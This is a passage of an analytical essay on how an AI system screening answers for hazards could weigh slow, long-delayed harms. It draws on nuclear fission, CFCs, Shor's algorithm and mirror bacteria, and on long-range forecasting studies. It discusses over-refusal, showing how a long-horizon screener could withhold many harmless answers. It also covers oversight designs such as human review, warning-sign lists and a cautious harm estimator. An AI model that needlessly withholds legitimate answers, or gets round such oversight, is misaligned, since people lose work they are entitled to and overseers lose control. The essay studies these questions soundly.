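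On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group in Paris, to say he might later cable to propose secrecy. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot about fission and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, so in March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists, who had independently found the same thing, sent their papers to a journal on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi then reluctantly agreed to ask the journal to delay them.

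At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would submit papers as usual to establish who was first, but journals would delay printing them, and laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists supported it. Bohr went along with it, although he doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion or that anyone could keep the important results secret.

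Joliot's group refused. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and his colleagues doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement. They also needed to publish first to raise money for research on nuclear power. A press release had mistakenly described their March result as confirming an earlier American one, so they thought the secret was already out. Finally, they expected a bomb to take many years, if it was possible at all. Weart notes that they were right about the bombs that physicists then had in mind, which would have used tons of natural uranium.

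On 22 April 1939 a French team published an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Within a week the British government had tried to buy up Belgian uranium, and German officials had held a conference on fission and begun to secure their own supplies. The first atomic bomb came more than six years after the paper. A one-month limit would have covered the conference and the attempts to secure uranium, but neither was a harm in itself.

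Many physicists still thought a weapon was a job for the next generation. In April 1939 Bohr said that making a bomb would take the efforts of an entire country. Early in 1940 *Scientific American* ran Harrington's article *Don't Worry—It Can't Happen* (1940). Frisch and Peierls made their calculation within months.

Secrecy worked in some later cases. In early 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish. Fermi lost his temper, but his department's administrator asked him to comply. German scientists later measured carbon themselves, got the wrong answer and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi and Anderson's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

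In June 1940 the physicists Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson published their discovery of neptunium because they hadn't connected it with fission. Producing neptunium is the first step towards making plutonium in a reactor, and plutonium was later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Protests over the paper helped the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee that screened American fission papers for hazards. It worked by post, without government participation.

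Badash and colleagues think that nobody could have suppressed the news of fission in January 1939, because several groups were close to the same discovery. Weart thinks that the plan to restrict publication that spring nearly succeeded. The two views are compatible because Weart means the measurements that followed the discovery, which far fewer laboratories could make. In early 1939 only the groups in Paris and at Columbia were trying to detect the neutrons released by fission.

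### Refrigerators, codes and mirror bacteria

The bomb required a long series of further discoveries, but chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), another slow danger, required hardly any. In 1928 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues, working for General Motors, proposed a CFC as a refrigerant. It didn't burn and wasn't poisonous, unlike the gases in many refrigerators of the time. Manufacturers later also used CFCs in spray cans and foams.

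In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would rise unchanged into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them up and release chlorine. The chlorine would then destroy ozone, which protects life on the ground from that light. One chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules because the reactions don't use it up. In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported in the same journal that ozone over Antarctica had fallen sharply each spring, the loss now known as the ozone hole. In 1987 governments agreed to cut CFC production under the Montreal Protocol.

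The invention came 46 years before the warning and 57 years before the hole. In 1928, none of the five limits in the table would have been long enough to include the harm. The hole came 11 years after the warning, so a fifteen-year limit would have been long enough in 1974.

The harm came from the ordinary use of millions of refrigerators, each of which did almost no damage, and from gases that last for decades in the air. A short-horizon answerer would have scored the new refrigerant very well, because it immediately protected people from poisonous leaks. A longer horizon alone wouldn't have helped much in 1928, because the answerer would also have needed chemistry that nobody yet had. Sydney Chapman published the first theory of how sunlight makes and destroys ozone only in 1930.

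In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer, which uses the physics of very small systems to calculate, could quickly find the factors of very large numbers. A common method of encryption is secure only because ordinary computers can't do this, and Shor's approach also breaks several related methods. By 2026, 32 years later, nobody had publicly shown a quantum computer large enough to break the encryption people use.

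Some of the harm could be settled before a code-breaking machine exists, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and read them later. Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 20 years, needs 8 years to replace its encryption, and faces such a machine in 15 years. Records it sends today will still be sensitive when the machine arrives, as will those it sends in the eighth year, which must stay secret until year 28. To protect everything, the hospital would have needed to finish replacing its encryption five years ago. Although Shor's algorithm has a long latency, a delay in responding to it does damage now.

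Publishing Shor's algorithm in 1994 was probably the right choice. Its publication allowed the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to ask for proposals for quantum-resistant encryption in 2016 and publish its first three finished standards in August 2024. If a far-sighted answerer had withheld the algorithm, somebody else might have found it later, leaving less time to prepare. An answerer with a ten-year limit would also have recommended publishing, but only because the limit hid the danger.

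The warning about mirror-image bacteria came before anyone could make them. Many of the molecules in living things come in one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and life on earth mostly uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* explains that viruses that normally infect bacteria couldn't attack it, and key parts of the human immune system couldn't detect it. Without these natural checks, it could in theory spread around the world.

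In December 2024 more than thirty scientists from ten countries described the risks of mirror-image organisms in *Science*. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) reports that they were concerned about infections in people, animals and plants. The experts Asimov Press cited thought such organisms were still decades away. If so, a ten-year limit would leave out the harm, and even a 25-year limit might.

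The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reported one scientist's objection that the warning said too little about how the immune system might respond and about the many existing drugs that could help. The criticism is reasonable, since nobody has observed an infection by a mirror bacterium, but it concerns how severe the harm would be and gives little reason to think the harm would come sooner or later than the warning suggests.

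As of 2026, nobody has built a mirror bacterium, but some of the groundwork exists. The World Health Organization's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (February 2026) says that scientists have begun early work towards one, and names complete mirror-image sets of genes and of proteins as possible key precursors. According to BBC Science Focus, the United Nations' scientific advisory board noted in March that laboratories had already made enzymes that can copy mirrored genetic material. The magazine still considers making a whole cell impossible for now. The board also expected further progress to make the work cheaper and increase the number of people who might attempt it.

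The response so far depends largely on persuasion. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy research organisation, recommended an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders not to create mirror bacteria. A funder can decline to pay for a mirror cell, but an AI answerer would face a harder problem. Drug researchers are interested in mirror-image molecules because the body's enzymes break them down slowly, so somebody who asks how to make a mirror protein may want a longer-lasting medicine. The answer might contribute to a mirror bacterium only if other people do the remaining work over many years.

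### Why these cases prove less than they seem to

All four cases appear here because harm followed or because experts fear it will, so they show that slow dangers exist but not how common they are. No one has counted the discoveries that stayed harmless, which an answerer with a long horizon might withhold needlessly.

The missing count matters even if the answerer is good at spotting danger. Suppose it considers 1,000 new findings, two of which will lead to a disaster in 25 years. If it catches both but also raises a false alarm about 5 per cent of the harmless ones, it withholds 52 answers, 50 of which would have done no harm. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. A history that covers only the two disasters would leave out the 50 false alarms and make the answerer look perfect.

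Nuclear physics has had false alarms too. In 1903 Rutherford suggested, half in jest, that a suitable detonator might set off a wave that would turn the whole earth into helium. In 1922 Francis Aston, who measured the weights of atoms, considered whether releasing the energy in hydrogen might detonate all the water on earth, but thought it too unlikely to take seriously. An answerer that looked far ahead at the time might have withheld results about radioactivity because of these fears. Those results did lead to real dangers, but different ones. Withholding them would also have delayed the use of radium to treat cancer.

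The list is probably also too short. A survey of slow dangers in 1970 would have left out CFCs, which had been in use for about forty years without anyone suspecting them of harm. Recent discoveries have had no time to do slow harm, and neither Shor's algorithm nor mirror bacteria has a date of harm from which to calculate a latency. The list also leaves out fast harms by design, such as an attack through a newly published software flaw. It therefore can't be used to work out what share of dangerous answers a five-year limit would catch.

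It is even harder to decide how much of a distant harm to attribute to a single answer. Weart gives a partial list of nine discoveries behind the atomic bomb, five published and four kept secret. Suppose the eventual harm was 1,000 on the answerer's scale. If each discovery was essential and nobody else would have made it, withholding any one of them would have prevented the harm, so each counts for all 1,000. If the harm is divided equally among the nine, each counts for about 111. If another laboratory would have published the same result within weeks, withholding it would have made almost no difference.

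Hazard screening counts only the difference an answer makes, which is the right measure for deciding whether to give it. But that difference depends on what other people know and are about to publish. The French and Columbia groups detected the neutrons from fission within weeks of each other, so keeping one result secret could have achieved little unless the other group also kept quiet. Keeping Fermi and Anderson's carbon measurement secret made more difference, because the German scientists who made the same measurement got it wrong. Few people could have predicted that mistake, even a year earlier.

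Historians find it hard to assign these shares even afterwards. Wellerstein thinks the letter about fission that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939 had very little effect on when the atomic bomb arrived, though popular accounts often trace the Manhattan Project to it. He gives more weight to a 1941 British report that persuaded the science administrator Vannevar Bush that a bomb was practical. If he is right, a screener who withheld the arguments in Einstein's letter would hardly have delayed the bomb.

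Past delays may also be a poor guide to the future, because AI could shorten them, perhaps unevenly. After the discovery of fission, about four years of research passed before the United States decided in late 1942 to go into production, and building and testing the bomb took less than three more years. If AI had cut the research to one year without speeding up the factories, the bomb would have arrived less than four years after the discovery. A five-year limit would then have included the bomb, which in reality took longer than that.

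A fixed limit would therefore catch some dangers that it used to miss, but people would have less time to prepare for them. Other delays would hardly change. AI might have discovered the ozone reactions long before 1974, but it wouldn't have made CFCs rise through the atmosphere any faster.

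## How far ahead can anyone forecast the consequences of knowledge?

A fifteen-year limit kept the chemist's answerer from using its judgement about year 25. If nobody can forecast 25 years ahead better than by guessing, the answerer lost nothing useful.

Evidence on long-range forecasting is thin because the forecasts take so long to check. In *How feasible is long range forecasting*, Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy reports that he learned little from studying past forecasting exercises that looked at least ten years ahead. Many forecasts were too vague to judge, others were hard to check, and few came with a probability. One 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion. The true figure was about 6.1 billion, but without a stated probability or margin of error it's unclear whether the forecast was a good one.

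Fitting curves to forecasting records hasn't settled how far ahead people can forecast either. The pseudonymous writer niplav used data from two forecasting websites, PredictionBook and Metaculus, to estimate when forecasting skill runs out, and got answers from less than a day to about 10²¹ years, depending on the method and the website. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that PredictionBook had many settled questions with a horizon of more than five years, while Metaculus had few.

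### Forecasts over 25 years

The best test so far is *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 to estimate risks over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. By 2022 he could check the estimates for all three periods.

Both groups estimated the likelihood that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would move or regions would break away. Four of the 1988 group and 11 of the 1997 group counted as experts on nuclear proliferation, and nine of the 1997 group counted as experts on borders and secession.

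The researchers used the Brier score, the square of the gap between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always answering "50 per cent" scores 0.25. They compared people with two simple rules. One always forecasts no change, and the other uses the frequency with which change actually occurred as its forecast for every candidate. The second rule has an unfair advantage because nobody knew that frequency beforehand.

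| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons** | | | |
| Always "no change" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| True frequency | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| **Borders** | | | |
| Always "no change" | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| True frequency | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Non-experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
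| Experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Over five years, the proliferation experts did no better than the simple rules, when only one of the 42 nuclear forecasts ended in a change. Over 10 and 25 years, they clearly beat both rules. Their 25-year forecasts gave an average probability of 72 per cent to the countries that went on to test weapons (India, Pakistan and North Korea) and 9 per cent to the others. Non-experts gave 52 and 13 per cent. When experts put a risk above 50 per cent, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for non-experts.

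Expertise made no difference in forecasting border changes. Experts and non-experts both beat the simple rules, though only narrowly over 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that expertise didn't help because political science has no principles for predicting when a border will move that are comparable to the well-defined engineering principles for building a bomb.

This is evidence of forecasting skill at 25 years, but it comes from favourable conditions. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects with known causes, and three countries account for all the nuclear events. They extended the trend and estimated that the proliferation experts would still beat a rule of always answering "50 per cent" a century ahead. That rule is easy to beat when events are rare. If 12 per cent of candidates change, somebody who knows nothing about any particular country can score about 0.11 by always answering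 "12 per cent". Always answering "50 per cent" scores 0.25, and lower scores are better.

The nuclear questions also concerned a technology that was more than forty years old. Forecasting who will acquire a known weapon is much more like judging who might copy a published method than like predicting in 1932 what the discovery of the neutron would lead to.

In 1997 the proliferation experts put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5 per cent on average, while the other forecasters said 13 per cent. No war came, so the experts scored better. Had one broken out, their Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. Forecasters with a good record on ordinary events can therefore still underestimate the chance of a catastrophe. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for such risks, because it heavily penalises a forecaster who calls a disaster nearly impossible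 and turns out to be wrong.

In a later tournament, held in 2022, 169 people forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in those subjects and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did equally well on the 38 questions settled by mid-2025, so this tournament doesn't show whose long-range judgement to trust either.

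### How AI forecasters stand in 2026

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tests AI systems on a thousand forecasting questions every two weeks. Some are about changes in published data, such as the number of protests in Niger, and others come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In the first round, the best language models did about as well as the typical member of the public and worse than superforecasters.

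By July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A system from the company Cassi AI was the first to rank above them on the market questions. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them.

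Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound. Dominus (2026) objects in *The Copier Line* that entrants receive the market's current price along with each market question. By Dominus' count in August, none of the 527 entrants, human or machine, had reliably beaten that price, so a system could get close to the top by copying it.

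In February Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI won one of Metaculus's seasonal cups for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI firms says such results are closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests.

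These contests cover short periods. The cup's questions had to be settled by September. ForecastBench includes questions about periods from seven days to ten years, but it began in 2024, so its first three-year forecasts don't come due until 2027 and its first ten-year ones until 2034. A new system joins the main ranking after only 50 days. Market questions still open at that point are scored against the crowd's latest estimate, which measures agreement with other forecasters rather than accuracy. The results so far support parity, or near parity, over weeks and months, but provide no evidence about decades.

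AI systems will still answer long-range questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040. It read websites for five minutes and answered 7 per cent, with sensible reasons. Nobody will be able to judge that estimate until 2040.

When developers have a model forecast past events, they can restrict the documents it reads, but telling it to use only what people knew in, say, 1995 doesn't make it forget what it learned in training. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested such instructions with nine models and 477 questions. The models' written reasoning appeared to follow the instructions, but their accuracy showed that they were still using what they had learned.

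Another approach is to test a model trained only on old text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained one on English writing from before 1931 and measured how surprising short descriptions of later events were to it. The surprise rose after 1930, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This is only a rough measure of foresight, because new names and vocabulary can also make a text surprising. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the model's answers expressed doubt that there would be a second world war and described a 2026 with steamships and railways.

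A model like this could in principle show whether anyone could have foreseen the atomic bomb from the physics of 1930. This one is too small to answer that question, and its training text included later information, such as the existence of the United Nations and the division of Germany. If it did predict a bomb, nobody could be sure that the prediction came from the physics of 1930 rather than from later text.

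Hazard screening also needs a harder type of forecast than these contests test. A screener has to predict what would happen if it answered and what would happen if it didn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there thought the systems had improved but still trailed the best human forecasters.

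A correct conditional forecast can still mislead about what an answer would cause. Suppose towns that ask about faulty valves suffer more break-ins, because badly run towns have both bad valves and unlocked gates. An answerer could correctly predict more break-ins in towns that receive its explanation, although the explanation causes none of them. The institute is testing whether AI can distinguish causes from correlations using Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved position in the game, change one thing and see what follows, which nobody can do with the publication of a discovery.

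### If distant effects are unknowable, can an answerer ignore them?

In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman imagines a bandit in what is now southern Germany, around 100 BC. On a whim, the bandit spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Hitler. Lenman argues that many ordinary acts affect which people are later born, so their consequences keep spreading for as long as there are people. Anyone can foresee only a tiny part of the total. He concludes that the foreseeable consequences give very little reason to believe that an act will have the best results overall, which is a serious problem for the view that an act's results make it right.

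Lenman's argument doesn't favor a short scoring horizon over a long one. The harms of the next five years and of the next fifty are both tiny parts of the total, so the argument counts against choosing answers by their overall results at any horizon. Lenman thinks unforeseeable consequences have no more bearing on whether somebody acted rightly than the consequences of an earthquake do. On that view, an answerer would be excused for ignoring consequences it couldn't foresee, but not for ignoring a foreseeable late harm, such as the spread of mirror bacteria.

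Hilary Greaves replied in *Cluelessness* (2016) by distinguishing two situations. In simple cluelessness, we have no reason to think the unknown effects favor one choice over another. Giving a stranger directions might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but refusing might do so just as easily. These possibilities cancel out, so we can decide by the foreseeable effects. Most questions an answerer receives are probably like this, and for them a short horizon loses nothing.

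In complex cluelessness, there are definite reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves discusses charities that save lives and so may change the size of the population, which could have large effects, good or bad. Shor's algorithm is a similar case for an answerer, because publishing it put encryption at risk and also gave people decades to replace it. Ignoring everything after ten years assumes that such effects cancel out, which nothing guarantees because they don't mirror each other.

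One response is that a rational agent should act on its best estimate anyway. Another is to accept that the evidence supports only a range. Suppose the chemist's answerer can estimate only that the complete method will do between 0 and 60 points of harm in year 25. The complete method then scores between −52 and 8, while the safer answer scores 3, so neither is better on every estimate. Andreas Mogensen argues in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) that a plausible rule for such cases permits either choice, which undermines many of the rankings people use to compare charities. A builder who finds that too permissive could add a rule of caution, such as preferring the answer with the better worst case, which here is the safer one.

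Christian Tarsney considers whether long-run effects wash out, meaning that they become so hard to predict that near-term effects dominate the calculation of an act's expected value. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), he models acts whose effects last until an unrelated event wipes them out. In the simplest case, if an act does 1 unit of good a year and its effects have a 1 per cent chance of being wiped out each year, its expected total is about 100 units. If the chance is 10 per cent, the total is about 10. The yearly chance works as a discount rate based on how long effects last.

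Tarsney concludes that somebody who maximises expected value and doesn't mind relying on minuscule probabilities of enormous outcomes should still give priority to the far future. But under some assumptions about the world, the case for doing so depends heavily on those probabilities.

His model suits hazard screening well, because withholding an answer usually makes a difference only until somebody else publishes it. For the finding that fission releases neutrons, that took weeks. If the finding is obscure, or the harm is irreversible, the difference can last a very long time. This supports giving little weight to the distant effects of most answers, but not ignoring all effects after a fixed date.

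### Recognising a danger without dating it

In 1939 a physicist could see that a chain reaction might power a weapon but could not predict that such a weapon would destroy a city in 1945. Szilard later recalled that Fermi, when he dismissed the call for secrecy, called a chain reaction only a remote possibility. The physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if it meant they might die of it.

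Tetlock and colleagues compare this sort of judgement to a structural engineer's. An engineer can say how the slope, the soil and the foundations affect the risk that a house will slide down a hill, but not when it will slide. They also recommend asking forecasters separately whether a nuclear weapon will ever be used in combat and, if so, by what date that becomes 25, 50 or 75 per cent likely.

For screening, whether a disaster could happen often matters more than when. Suppose the chemist's complete method could lead to a disaster with a harm of 600, but the answerer doesn't know when. Without the disaster the method scores 8, and the safer answer scores 3. The safer answer is the better choice if the disaster's expected harm is more than 5, which means a probability above about 0.8 per cent. The answerer can make this choice without knowing the date or a precise probability, since a rough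 estimate like Fermi's ten per cent is well above that threshold.

Suppose a published method carries a steady 2 per cent chance of disaster each year. The chance is about 10 per cent over five years and 64 per cent over fifty, so an answerer that looks only five years ahead misses most of the danger. We can calculate the fifty-year figure without special insight into the 2070s if we have reason to think the risk will persist. In Tetlock's study, though, most forecasters who put a risk at 10 per cent or more over five years raised their estimate too little for longer periods.

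The answerer still needs to know how soon other people would find the same thing, and it helps to know whether a defence could be ready first. But predicting when others would find it means forecasting the progress of laboratories working now, often over only months or a few years, which is closer to what forecasters have shown they can do.

Recognising a bare possibility isn't enough either. When Aston wondered whether releasing the energy in hydrogen might detonate the oceans, nobody could rule it out. If the harm in the chemist's case were 6 million instead of 600, a probability of less than one in a million would be enough to withhold the method. Few people could honestly say that a speculative danger was less likely than that, so an answerer that worked this way would refuse many harmless questions. This is Tarsney's problem with minuscule probabilities again. Fission in 1939 differed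 from Aston's oceans because there was a specific route to the harm, and physicists could test each step of it.

### What a superhuman answerer would change

Some slow dangers, like that of CFCs, went unseen because people had not yet discovered the relevant science. An answerer capable of working out that science could have recognised the danger without predicting how many refrigerators people would buy. Greater intelligence should help a lot with dangers of this kind.

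It should help less with predicting dates. War hastened the atomic bomb, and that war, like any other, depended on many small events and decisions. Weather forecasters face a similar limit, since tiny errors in their starting measurements grow until they make the forecast useless.

There is some evidence that skill extends foresight. According to Hindustan Times, a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. That is a fivefold gain. Another would extend the range to about four years, and a third to about twenty. There is no evidence that either further gain is possible, and the returns to skill may shrink quickly.

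Forecasting contests may also reward the wrong habits for this job. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. They usually start from how often similar things have happened before and adjust a little, which works well for elections and protests. A new kind of technology has little such history, so forecasters have to reason from how it works. An AI's tournament results might therefore be a poor guide to whether it would spot the next slow danger.

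People would also have trouble checking a superhuman answerer's predictions. If it had predicted in 1928 that CFCs would open a hole in the ozone layer in the 1980s, nobody could have confirmed the date except by waiting. But chemists could have tested each step of the ozone chemistry in a laboratory.

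## Can slow dangers be caught without giving the answerer a long horizon?

A short horizon stops the answerer from weighing a harm in year 25, but there are other ways to look for it. Human reviewers can assess it, or builders can write a list of warning signs in advance. Builders can also add a separate system that only estimates harm, or repeat the short-horizon screening whenever somebody asks a follow-up question.

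### People judge the long run

In the simplest arrangement, the answerer counts harm over the next year and a human reviewer considers the decades after that. Carlsmith suggests a similar division for AI systems that do safety research. The systems could write papers, look for bugs and run short experiments without any long-term goals, while people used their own judgement to check that nothing the systems proposed would poison the drinking water a century later. MONA uses the same arrangement in training, where the overseer may look as far ahead as they like. Barak and Edelman's imagined firm, with a human chief executive and AI engineers, also divides the work this way.

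Review works well when the danger is plain to anyone who looks for it. In the waterworks example, the answerer had a one-year limit and released the full description of the valve's flaw. A reviewer who knew that thousands of towns used the same valve would have stopped it without needing to know when an attack might come.

Carlsmith considers whether the arrangement fails if some tasks are both long-term and beyond human ability, a worry he associates with Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. In one version of this worry, people will be safe only if somebody performs a "pivotal act" that prevents everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. The act might be so large, and take so long, that only a very capable AI aiming at distant results could manage it.

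Carlsmith finds some merit in this argument but thinks it skips a step. A task may need long-range planning even if the system doing the planning cares only about the approval it gets today. This is true of his example of making a billion dollars, but only because the user can recognise a good step. He mentions steerable nanotechnology, Yudkowsky's favoured example, as a task that people might be unable to check.

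People can often check whether an answer works even if they could not have produced it, but checking whether it is safe is harder. A plan for making money succeeds if one route works, and the user can follow that route. An answer is safe only if no route from it leads to disaster, so the reviewer has to think of the routes. Other chemists can check a step-by-step account of how the chemist's method could lead to misuse in year 25, but somebody has to write that account first, and an answerer with a five-year limit has no reason to do so.

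A builder could ask another system to write the best case against releasing each answer, and reward it immediately for arguments that reviewers find sound. The system's training horizon would stay short, but its forecasts would have to cover decades. It would also learn to alarm reviewers unless they rewarded it for reporting when it found no case against release.

Even experts who hear a good argument may reject it. When Szilard called for secrecy in 1939, Fermi rejected his argument at first and Joliot's group rejected it throughout, though few people alive were better able to judge the danger.

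Careful review is also slow. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) requires a scientist who wants federal money for an experiment that might make a germ more dangerous to prepare a risk assessment with a panel of at least five qualified people. An independent national body then reviews the project, if possible within 90 days. That may be workable for grant proposals, but suppose an answerer handles ten million questions a day and refers one in a thousand to a person. At twenty minutes each, reviewing those 10,000 answers would take more than 400 people working eight-hour days. Nobody would read the rest, so most of the screening would depend on how the system chose which answers to refer.

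### Warning signs in place of forecasts

The system could choose which answers to hold back for review without forecasting anything. Its builders would give it a list of warning signs, and it would hold back any answer that showed one. Armstrong and O'Rorke instead listed the answers that their system could give.

| Warning sign | Slow danger that shows it | Could anyone have listed it in time? |
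|---|---|---|
| A reaction that keeps itself going and releases energy | Szilard's chain reaction (1933) | Yes. Soddy had imagined a detonator for the earth's energy in 1903 |
| Something that copies itself and has no natural enemies | Mirror bacteria | Yes. Imported rabbits overran much of Australia in the 19th century |
| A method that breaks a protection many people rely on | Shor's algorithm (1994) | Yes. People have broken codes for centuries |
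| A substance that builds up because nothing removes it | CFCs (1928) | Probably not. Few people worried about gases that seemed harmless until decades later |

To apply the list, the system compares an answer with the signs, without computing anything about next year or the next century. It doesn't need to know when a danger would arrive, because people can often recognise a possible danger long before they can date it. An answer describing the neutron in 1932 would show none of the signs, while one describing Szilard's idea a year later would show the first.

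The people who write the list do the long-range reasoning. "Copies itself" is on it because somebody has already thought about what happens after years of copying. The answerer relies on their foresight, so it misses any kind of danger they didn't foresee. The CFC row is an example, because an engineer in 1928 would have counted the gas's stability as an advantage.

American rules on dangerous biology also depended on scientists imagining a danger before officials could write rules for it. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the older rules relied on a limited list of regulated pathogens. Such a list would not cover a bacterium that nobody has made. The 2026 policy instead names seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful, helping it spread or infect new kinds of host, or reviving an extinct one. A footnote counts the creation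 of mirror organisms under the first outcome. The policy came out nineteen months after the warning in *Science*.

Broader signs would catch more dangers, but they would also match harmless things. A sourdough starter copies itself, and a campfire is a self-sustaining reaction that releases energy. The builders could narrow the sign to dangerous reactions, but then the system would again have to forecast which reactions are dangerous. The 2026 policy has the same difficulty. It bans an experiment only if the experiment involves one of the seven outcomes and "could result in significant negative societal consequences", which somebody has to predict.

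A detailed list would also help an adversary by pointing to the ideas its authors feared most. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard, and it gives the builders a reason to keep the list secret. But secrecy makes it harder for outside scientists to notice what is missing.

### A separate estimator of harm

A separate system could do the forecasting and report only the probability that an answer would lead to harm. A fixed rule would block the answer if that probability was too high. Trainers would reward the forecasting system for accuracy, not for preventing harm, so it would have no incentive to exaggerate a danger to get an answer blocked.

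*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) examines how such an estimator could be cautious without knowing which theory of the world is right. It compares the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories, all of which fit the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows who. If the committee averages its members' estimates, the others can outweigh the one who is right. If it always follows the most worried member, it never understates the danger, but one unreasonable member can block everything.

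Their rule follows the most worried member among those whose theories remain plausible. The estimator ranks the theories by their probability given the evidence. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all the likelier ones. It then reports the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory gives. These invented figures apply the rule to the chemist's complete method:

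| Theory | Probability that it is right | Probability of disaster if it is |
|---|---|---|
| The method stays too difficult for small groups | 60% | 1% |
| It becomes easy, but defences keep up | 30% | 2% |
| It becomes easy, and defences fail | 10% | 40% |

The average probability of disaster is 5.2 per cent. With α at 0.2, the estimator drops the third theory because its 10 per cent share is less than a fifth of the total. It then reports 2 per cent. With α at 0.05, it keeps all three theories and reports 40 per cent. If the operators block anything above 10 per cent, the choice of α determines whether the chemist gets the method.

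Bengio and colleagues prove that the true theory will probably always remain among those the estimator keeps if α is less than the chance of failure that the operators accept, multiplied by the probability that the estimator gave the true theory at the start. If they accept a 5 per cent chance of failure and the true theory started at 10 per cent, α must be below 0.005. As long as the true theory remains, the estimate can't be lower than the true probability. There is no guarantee if the true theory was never among the candidates, as would have been the case for an estimator built in 1928 without any theory in which chlorine destroys ozone.

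One experiment tested the rule on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. An agent plays for up to 25 turns, and the machine explodes if it pays out more than a set amount, so seeking high rewards is dangerous. With a very small α, the estimator blocked almost everything, and the agent seldom died but earned little. With α near 1, it blocked little, and the agent often died. At intermediate values, the rule did about as well as a plain average of the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. This is only weak support for the extra caution, because the guarantee requires a very small α, which made the agent nearly useless.

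In this game, any harm comes on the same turn as the action that causes it. The 2024 paper's main illustration also extends only one step ahead. The mathematics requires harm to be an event that either happens or doesn't, so a builder could define it as a disaster within fifty years, but the experiment did not test how well estimates over that period would work.

Slow harms raise a difficulty that the slot machine avoids. Suppose two theories agree about everything until year 25, when one of them predicts a disaster. No earlier observation can favour either, so the ratio of their probabilities does not change. With a small enough α, the estimator keeps the alarming theory and blocks the answer for 25 years. Bengio and colleagues list a closely related open problem, in which some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still treat harmless actions as harmful. The estimator should do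 better when people can test part of the danger now, as they could with the ozone chemistry.

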